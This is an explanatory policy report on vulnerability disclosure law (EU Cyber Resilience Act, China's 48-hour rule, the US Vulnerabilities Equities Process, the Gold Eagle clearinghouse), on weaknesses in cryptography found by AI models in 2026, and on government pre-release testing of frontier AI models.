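If the engineers had only a suspicion on Friday evening and confirmed it at 11:00 on Saturday, the first two deadlines would each fall 17 hours later. That could tempt a company to investigate slowly. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* tells manufacturers not to delay the first report for a deep technical analysis.

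The first report requires little more than a title, a summary, and the names of the manufacturer, product and version, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published Step-by-Step Single Reporting Platform Instructions on 31 July 2026* (2026). The manufacturer does not have to describe the nature of the flaw or the exploit until the 72-hour mark. For the router maker, the hard part on Saturday is having someone on duty who can recognise a reportable case and has the authority to file.

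Article 14 sets no deadline for fixing a vulnerability, and a manufacturer that never finds a remedy does not have to submit the final report. From December 2027, however, other parts of the Act will require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities without delay.

### Why most AI findings fall outside the Act

When OpenAI's Astra model discovered two zero-days in Google's V8, OpenAI had no duty under Article 14 to tell a European authority, because it does not make V8 and finding flaws in its own test is not exploitation by a malicious actor. OpenAI's report to Google did not by itself require Google to notify an authority either. CRA Compliance Hub's *Actively exploited vulnerability* notes that flaws found through good-faith research, internal audits or a researcher's report do not count as actively exploited unless there is evidence of malicious use.

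The same reasoning applies to the thousands of open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers. If attackers start exploiting one of them, a company whose product contains the flawed code must report once it confirms that the product is affected. A flaw in a popular open-source library could therefore lead many manufacturers to report at once. "Open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use, will also have reporting duties from 11 December 2027. An AI developer that is also a manufacturer, for example of a desktop app that it sells in the EU, has the same duties as any other manufacturer.

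Finders may still report voluntarily. The Act's recitals say that anyone should be able to notify a CSIRT or ENISA of any vulnerability in a covered product. But ENISA's platform does not yet accept voluntary reports, so an AI developer would have to contact a national team directly. European authorities therefore hear about a flaw late, when somebody is already under attack, and are not automatically told about the much larger number of unfixed flaws that AI developers know about.

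### The reporting platform since September

The platform opened on schedule, although ENISA had published its web address only the day before. Its interface is only in English. Companies cannot connect their own systems to it, so a person has to type each report into a browser. A company representative can file up to 20 reports before a national team verifies their connection to the manufacturer, so urgent warnings don't have to wait for verification.

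At launch the platform also miscalculated the second deadline, showing the fuller notification as due 48 hours after the early warning arrived instead of 72 hours after the manufacturer became aware. If the router maker had filed its early warning at 20:00 on Friday, the platform would have marked the next report overdue from 20:00 on Sunday, 22 hours before the legal deadline. NCSC Ireland's guidance contains the same 48-hour rule, so a company could feel penalised for filing its early warning sooner. ENISA promised a correction. It upgraded the platform to version 1.3 on 4 November and was then still updating the documentation, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

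When the platform is down, manufacturers must wait until it is back up to file. Ireland accepts urgent warnings by email during an outage, but these emails do not satisfy the legal duty. ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028, so it may take a long time to learn whether the warnings prevent attacks.

### China's 48-hour rule

In China, the duty to report begins much earlier, when a vendor learns of a flaw in its product, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products require the vendor to report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The ministry issued the regulations with the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration, and they took effect on 1 September 2021. The report covers the affected versions, the technical features of the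 flaw and the harm it could do. In the router case, the Chinese report would be due at 18:00 on Sunday.

The regulations only encourage finders to report to the ministry, but they restrict what else finders may do. A finder may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, unless it has consulted the vendor and the ministries have assessed the case. It also may not publish tools made to exploit the flaw, or give an unpublished finding to any organisation or person abroad other than the vendor. A Chinese AI company whose model finds a flaw in Chrome may therefore tell Google, but not the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, an American body that often mediates between finders and vendors.

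The ministry has treated its encouragement to report almost as an order. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the software. Alibaba Cloud was not the vendor, but the following month Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

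The best public evidence that such reports reach Chinese intelligence comes from *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso. The regulations direct the industry ministry to share its reports with CNCERT/CC, China's national response team. *Sleight of Hand* found that this team shares vulnerability reports with partners including the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service behind many Chinese hacking operations. This establishes that the service has access, but not that Chinese hackers used a particular flaw from a vendor's compulsory report in an attack.

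Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 adds circumstantial evidence. It noted that groups based in China were using more zero-days, and judged that this probably reflected the first full year of the rules. But a one-year rise could have other causes, since those groups also find and buy flaws by other means, and the Ministry of State Security already ran a national vulnerability database before 2021.

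Foreign companies have begun to act on the suspicion anyway. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had stopped giving some Chinese security companies early samples of exploit code, which it shares to help them prepare defences. The restriction applied in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to their government. The reporting rule, which is supposed to give defenders early warning, therefore caused Chinese defenders to lose some of it.

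### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

American agencies also look for flaws, and they sometimes want to keep them secret. If the NSA discovers one in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, whose fix would protect everyone who installs it, or stay silent and use the flaw to spy. The government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The White House published the current VEP charter in November 2017.

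An agency that knows of a new flaw that is not public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. Disagreements they cannot settle go to the Equities Review Board, which has ten members: the departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the CIA. The FBI takes part through Justice, and the NSA through Defense. The board votes if it cannot reach consensus. The government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days of a decision to disclose, and the board reconsiders any decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

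The charter lists what the board must consider:

- on defence, how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would actually install a fix
- on intelligence and law enforcement, how valuable the flaw is and whether agencies have another way to get the same information
- on business and diplomacy, how companies and other countries would react if they learned that the government had known

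It assigns no weights to these, so two boards could reach opposite decisions about the same flaw. AI changes one of the inputs, the chance that someone else will find the flaw. In 2017 the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year, while Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15% to 20%. Both estimates predate models that search code at scale. If the true rate is now much higher, a flaw kept for espionage is more likely to reach criminals or a rival state first, and the case for disclosure is stronger. A yearly review also looks slow, given how quickly AISI found that models' hacking ability was improving.

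Some flaws never reach the board. The government's agreements with foreign partners or private companies can restrict disclosure, and a classified annex contains further exclusions. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way to unlock an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California. It said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency can therefore avoid review by buying a working tool without the technical details of the flaw it exploits.

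The US government publishes few numbers on the flaws it discloses or keeps. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that vendors fixed before the agency told them and flaws the agency kept. The NSA did not say how many flaws it had reviewed, or how long it had used any of them before disclosure. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the first annual count for the 2023 fiscal year, when agencies disclosed 39 flaws, including ten reconsidered from earlier years. The count omitted the number of flaws kept, so outsiders cannot calculate the share disclosed.

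### Does the process cover a flaw that a company's AI model finds?

The VEP does not bind private companies. Anthropic can report a flaw to the software's maintainer without asking the board, which has no power to keep it silent. It is harder to say what happens when a company also gives the flaw to an agency.

The VEP charter covers only flaws that are not "publicly known", and it counts a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it. The VEP therefore does not apply if Anthropic tells both a maintainer and the NSA about a flaw. There is no need to review whether to inform a vendor that already knows, but the NSA could still exploit the flaw until users install a fix, and the VEP does not require a review of that use.

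If the company tells the agency first, or tells only the agency, the process should apply on a natural reading of the charter, because the government then knows of a flaw that the vendor does not. An agreement with the company could still limit what the agency may disclose. The process more clearly applies if government staff find a flaw by running a company's model themselves, because the government has then made the discovery. However, the charter is executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress. A 2017 bill to put the process into law did not pass.

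A board used to reviewing small numbers of vulnerabilities would also struggle with the number that AI can find. Anthropic alone had sent maintainers 5,087 reports by early November 2026, about 130 times the number of flaws that the US government disclosed in fiscal 2023.

### Gold Eagle, the AI clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which also covers early government access to frontier models, called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said that it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. Participation is voluntary. The Treasury Department houses Gold Eagle, and Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the other officials the order put in charge: the National Cyber Director, the secretaries of defence and homeland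 security, and the directors of the NSA and of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The clearinghouse is meant to stop several organisations from scanning the same software and reporting the same flaw. It checks that reported flaws are real, and then engineers from government and industry rank them and work on fixes. The White House says open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure helped build the system. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, an official says the search for flaws will also use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

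Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake platform. The Record calls the coordination hub the "Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINTS)". That is the full name of VINCE, a system that the institute's CERT Coordination Center has run since 2020 for finders and vendors to discuss flaws privately. The hub is therefore probably VINCE or a version of it. If so, Gold Eagle builds on an established disclosure channel.

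Gold Eagle could relieve two of the bottlenecks in AI-assisted disclosure if it supplies skilled reviewers to check findings and engineers to write fixes that maintainers can use. The need is growing quickly. The research group Epoch AI counted roughly 1,500 high- and critical-severity CVE records in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly peak, according to *Policy Pulse*. But if Gold Eagle mainly speeds up discovery and validation, it will give the same overloaded volunteers more work. The launch statement gave no figures for flaws received or fixed.

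To remove duplicates, the clearinghouse must collect details of flaws from each participant before anyone has fixed them. At the launch, officials were still designing a way to distribute the information without leaks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had noted after the June order that the order left open who could take part.

Gold Eagle also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats and vulnerabilities under its terms. The Act was due to expire in September 2026, and an official warned in July that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

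That law also lets federal agencies use information shared under it only for listed purposes, chiefly protecting systems from cyber threats, responding to serious physical or economic harm, and dealing with certain crimes. The list seems to rule out ordinary espionage using a flaw that a company shared so it could be fixed. But an agency might argue that breaking into a foreign hacking group's servers protects American systems, and the company could hardly check what the agency had done. Neither the White House announcement nor The Record's account of the launch says whether flaws submitted to Gold Eagle go through the VEP, or mentions any rule against the NSA exploiting them in the meantime.

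### Three days to patch federal systems

The June order also told CISA to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. Eight days later, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which updates and combines two older directives. One gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. The other usually gave them two weeks to fix recent flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

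The new deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. They depend on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much control the attacker would gain. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies have three days to patch a flaw if the system is exposed, the flaw has been exploited, the exploit can be automated, and the attacker would gain full control. Lower-risk flaws can wait, so the directive shifts effort towards the most dangerous flaws rather than shortening every deadline.

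CISA was already setting deadlines under the directive in July. On 14 July it added flaws in Microsoft SharePoint and in a SonicWall remote-access product to the catalogue, with a deadline of 17 July. It also added a flaw in a Microsoft login service that day, with a deadline of 28 July. Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive, to meet the new timetable in full.

Three days is a sensible target against automated intrusions like those of autumn 2026. But it leaves little time to test updates, and faulty ones can do damage. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The directive applies only to federal civilian agencies. The June order calls for CISA to make AI-enabled security tools easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain, but it sets no patching deadline for them.

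### The risk of collecting unpatched flaws

A single database of unfixed flaws would be very useful to a thief. In 2015 Mozilla, which develops Firefox, found that an intruder had read about 53 severe flaws in its private bug tracker. Ten of them were still unpatched when the intruder gained access, and an attacker used one to steal files from Firefox users. Governments have lost such secrets too. The NSA used a Windows flaw for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit, EternalBlue, in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, after the agency warned it, but many machines still lacked the fix when the WannaCry malware spread worldwide in May.

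In October 2023, while the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security experts raised this danger in an open letter. They asked lawmakers to forbid governments from using reported flaws for intelligence or offence, and to delay reporting until a remedy existed. In *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"*, Kelly reports a further concern that the duty would make companies less receptive to good-faith researchers. The final law partly addresses this concern by exempting flaws that only researchers have found, but Article 14 does not ban offensive use.

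In exceptional cases, such as when wider sharing would itself create an imminent high risk, the national team that receives a European report can delay passing it on, and ENISA at first receives only part of the content. The manufacturer can request this treatment but cannot postpone its own filing. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) still calls the resulting registry "an extraordinary target". Delaying a report makes a leak less likely, but defenders in other countries get the warning later.

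The danger of a leak depends heavily on what each store holds. Every flaw reported under Article 14's exploitation rule is already known to at least one attacker, so a leak would only spread it to more. The early warning also contains few technical details. China's ministry and Gold Eagle collect flaws that no attacker may know about, and a theft from either could turn thousands of private findings into attacks. The EU rule therefore seems worthwhile even if its warnings prove only moderately useful.

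Gold Eagle has to justify a greater risk. It could reduce that risk by leaving technical details with the finder until an engineer needs them and deleting them once a fix is out. A published rule that no agency may exploit a flaw submitted for repair would also give companies a reason to take part. Without such a rule, a foreign software maker has much the same reason to distrust a clearinghouse that the NSA director helps run as Microsoft has to distrust China's reporting system.

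## What should happen when AI finds a weakness that has no quick fix?

In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. Nobody can fix these weaknesses within a disclosure window of 30 or even 90 days.

### Why mathematics is harder to repair than code

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message or wrote a program. Both depend on a published mathematical method, called an algorithm, which programmers turn into code. If a programmer makes a mistake, the maintainer corrects the code without changing the algorithm.

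A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm affects every program that uses it, including programs without bugs. Browsers, phones and payment cards rely on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two older methods that protect most web connections. To replace them, many companies have to adopt the same new algorithm, because two computers can communicate securely only if both support it. Some devices have the old method built into their chips and will need new hardware.

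Replacing a weak cryptographic algorithm takes a long time. In 2005, researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a hash function then used in most digital signatures. Others carried out a practical attack in 2017. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, does not plan to retire SHA-1 completely until the end of 2030.

Organisations have already started to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, because a large quantum computer could break both. NIST has approved post-quantum algorithms based on different mathematics. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the switch. The most important systems must switch by 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for signatures.

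Switching to new encryption does not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years until the switch, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, an attacker will be able to read some of the data while it still needs to be secret. Suppose a hospital switches at the end of 2030, four years from now, and its records must stay secret for ten years. The last records it sends under the old method are safe only if nobody can break that method before the end of 2040. Signatures are less vulnerable to a late switch, because a forger usually has to break the algorithm while other people still trust it.

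Disclosure can shorten both *y* and *z*. If the finder names the weak algorithm, the hospital may switch sooner, but attackers also learn where to look. Much of the disagreement about publication is about which effect is larger.

### Attacks on HAWK and shortened AES

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks it had found with Mythos Preview. The first weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review at NIST. HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited, and used it to shorten the search for the secret key. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security,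 but the scheme would then lose much of its appeal.

The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version shortened to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack of its kind, but it requires the defender to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, far more than anyone could obtain in practice.

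Neither result affected a system in use, so Anthropic could follow something close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. It told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list when it published. NIST reviews candidates in public so that people will attack them before anyone depends on them.

The July work also suggests how easily someone else could find a more dangerous weakness. Each attack cost about $100,000 in model use, which many governments and some criminal groups could afford if they had a comparable model. In the AES project, the model first reported that there was nothing to find and made progress only after a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas. A rival who knew that an attack existed would have a reason to keep trying after the same early failures.

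The model found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic ended its account by asking how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with an immediate real-world impact.

### The December warnings

This question may already have arisen in practice. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US government had been in private talks with the leading AI companies since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption.

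Outsiders first heard rumours. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that by 29 November, cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess new attacks. On 30 November, Anthropic published results about lattices, which underlie some of NIST's post-quantum standards. These results are separate from the weaknesses behind the December warnings, though many people confused the two.

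On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use", but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Eight technology companies endorsed the call, including Cloudflare, whose chief executive, Matthew Prince, said it had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

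Britain's NCSC, which the NSA had also briefed, confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the finding was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They added that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, and that they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

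### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA reportedly made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the government asked for a pause, but he could not establish whether every company complied. He says some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

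The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. That could be true even if the agency had asked for limits on one line of research. Two news organisations reported a request, so some such conversation probably took place, but its terms are uncertain.

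| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography in use | Confirmed | US agencies, the NCSC and both companies |
| NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them | Stated by the finders | Joint statement of 5 December |
| The NSA asked for a pause in research | Reported and disputed | Unnamed sources; the NSA rejects the reports |
| Google made similar progress, to a lesser extent | Reported | VandeHei |
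| The weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves | Unconfirmed | An expert's inference and an unnamed source |

The last claim shows how hard it is to warn defenders without helping attackers. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods that it does not approve for government use, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken them, and it suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that an ordinary computer might be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a term cryptographers use more loosely than most people do.

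### How much to publish, and when

Withholding the method gives defenders time to switch before attackers learn it. A company that withholds can still publish later, but it cannot take back what it has published. The time gained depends on how soon someone else finds the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within a few months. They have not said whether these were the same ones, but if they were, a third team could plausibly find them too.

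The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The companies cited her in defence of their testing, which they have an obvious interest in continuing, but her argument is still persuasive against a long pause. If China or a criminal group can reach the same result, American researchers who stop looking lose the chance to warn anyone. Her argument also weakens the case for long secrecy, because keeping a method secret protects nobody once an adversary has found it.

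Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues for openness. He says that vague warnings cause panic, and that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. The warnings did cause confusion. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* also points out that operators have little basis for deciding which systems to replace first unless they know which algorithms are affected.

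Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, since fewer people can check the result. It also leaves open whether the NSA already knew about the weakness. Soghoian offers no evidence that it did, but he argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in any decision to keep such a weakness secret. He doubts that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers attacks on mathematics.

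A neutral coordinator could take some of these decisions away from the companies and the NSA. CIRG offers to advise on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected. Its 21 members work mostly at universities, in the United States, Europe and Singapore. Anthropic gave several of them its lattice results on 16 November, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared two weeks later. The group found that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and, against NIST's standards, vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. It advised organisations to continue the switch, use the highest security level they can, and design systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly.

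That review was quick and useful, but its results were safe to publish. If a result were dangerous, CIRG would have to keep a secret that could move markets, and some of its members also work for companies that sell or invest in cryptographic technology. It would need rules on conflicts of interest and on who gets told. CIRG also has no power to make a company submit a finding or a government release one.

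The best compromise is probably to name the affected algorithms and key sizes soon and withhold the method for longer. Information about which algorithms are affected is already leaking, so each week of secrecy hurts defenders more than attackers. A finder can sometimes prove its claim without revealing the method by solving a public challenge, such as recovering the secret key for a test curve, but only if the attack is practical to run. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

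### Allies and everyone else

RSA and elliptic curves protect banks in Frankfurt as much as those in New York, but the companies mention telling only the US government, and the NCSC heard from the NSA. The EU's 24-hour rule would not have required more disclosure, because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using. Allies' access to the details therefore depends on what the US government chooses to share. Other governments may wonder whether they are hearing everything, because the NSA and GCHQ, the NCSC's British parent agency, also break codes as part of their work.

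Telling every government the method would be reckless, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely and some governments would use the method to spy. An ally can protect itself without the method, but it needs to know which algorithms to replace first, how soon an attack might become practical, and whether larger keys help in the meantime. The United States has a selfish reason to share that much, since it would want the same warning if a laboratory in Paris made the next discovery.

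Companies that make browsers, operating systems and payment networks need more detail, because everyone else waits for their updates. Cloudflare got a briefing, and Anthropic and OpenAI can use what they know to decide which of their own systems to move first, but a hospital or a small software company has only the public warnings. NIST could narrow that gap most fairly by publishing a replacement schedule for each algorithm. According to Soghoian, NIST said on 3 December that it would soon release a faster timeline for retiring the older standards.

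### Can the government keep a mathematical result secret?

US officials have fewer legal powers over private research than the December events might suggest. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, they can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, including work done for it under contract. The NSA can classify its own analysis of the companies' findings, but a theorem that Anthropic proved with its own staff and money does not become classified just because the company reported it. Congress has passed no law for cryptography like the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it.

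The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors only through the patent system, so a company can avoid it by not applying for a patent on its attack. If a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. An applicant who breaks it can face two years in prison, while one who obeys can claim compensation. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering his encryption device. After protests, the government withdrew it within months.

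After that dispute, the NSA looked for a voluntary arrangement. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, but the practice faded as the field grew. The 2026 consultation resembles that arrangement, except that the NSA now has to persuade a few large companies instead of a scattered academic field.

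If persuasion failed, the government could ask a court to forbid publication, but the First Amendment makes such an order, called a prior restraint, very hard to obtain. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government's own assessment that the new weaknesses pose no immediate and widespread threat would weaken its case under that test. It would have a stronger case for blocking the details of a working attack on bank encryption. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, relying partly on the Atomic Energy Act, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

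A request to stop research is harder to challenge than a ban on publishing, partly because the Supreme Court has never settled how far the First Amendment protects research itself. Officials may try to persuade a company to keep quiet but may not coerce it, as the Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in 2024. It is hard for outsiders to tell persuasion from coercion when the same government can delay the company's next model.

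Secrecy agreements are easier to enforce. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review, and let the government take his profits from a book he published without permission. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the December findings have sworn to keep them secret. If so, an outside cryptographer who accepted a briefing may be less free to speak than one who worked out the weakness alone.

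## Should developers have to notify a government before releasing a model?

Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and no federal law required them to tell the government what those models could do. Since June 2026 the White House has asked developers to let it examine their most capable models before release. The EU, California and China have binding rules with very different requirements.

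### Notice, testing, waiting and approval

People often use "pre-release review" for four separate measures:

| Measure | What the developer does | Can the government stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells the government about the model | Not through the notice itself |
| Government testing | Lets officials examine the model | Not through the test itself |
| Waiting period | Holds the release for a fixed time | Only until the time runs out |
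| Approval | Holds the release until the government agrees | Yes |

Under American law, companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and usually wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may go ahead, and the government normally has to persuade a court to block the deal. A drug maker, by contrast, cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so slow or unsure officials keep a drug off the market but don't stop a merger.

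A voluntary programme can become an approval requirement in practice, even if its rules don't change. This happens if developers never feel able to refuse when officials ask for a few more days.

### Choices in designing a rule

A notification rule needs a trigger that determines which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly based it on the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can work that out in advance. A trigger based on what the model can do is closer to the real concern, but it only works once there is a model to evaluate and a good test of its abilities.

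When to require notice is also a compromise. Early notice gives officials time to prepare, but the model may change a lot before launch. If officials first see the model a week before launch, they test nearly the finished product, but any delay disrupts customers and costs the developer sales. A notification rule also has to cover updates that make an existing model more capable.

Which agency receives the notice affects how much developers will trust the process. The NSA knows more about advanced hacking than a civilian agency does, but it also breaks into foreign networks and might want to use a new model for that. A civilian standards agency has less of a conflict of interest and can publish more.

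The developer might give the government only the model's name and release date, or it might add test results, security plans and access to the model. Officials can run many tests while the developer hosts the model. Keeping a copy of the weights on government computers lets officials test without the developer watching, but it also gives thieves a second target. Confidentiality rules therefore have to protect the weights as well as trade secrets and any vulnerabilities the testers find.

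Someone also has to decide what happens after a bad result. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a closed list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Officials would give written reasons, and the developer could appeal. If the deadline passed without a decision, the developer could release the model. Without that default, an official who fears blame for a dangerous release would have reason to keep waiting.

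### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave officials 60 days to create, among other things, a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

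The other is a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, though many summaries describe them as a period before public release. A developer that hands over a model on 1 March could therefore release it to partners on 31 March and to the public later, after a partner stage whose length the order does not state. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow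 product releases.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models and sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. It does not specify what happens if the tests go badly or the 30 days run out. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose review reached day 45 could not rely on the order to sue over the delay.

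The administration gave up little with the disclaimer. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would have stopped an attempt.

### The testing agreements with CAISI

The government was testing models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

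The newer agreements cover testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which helps because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability when it refuses the task. As announced, the agreements provide for testing and research but not for government approval of releases.

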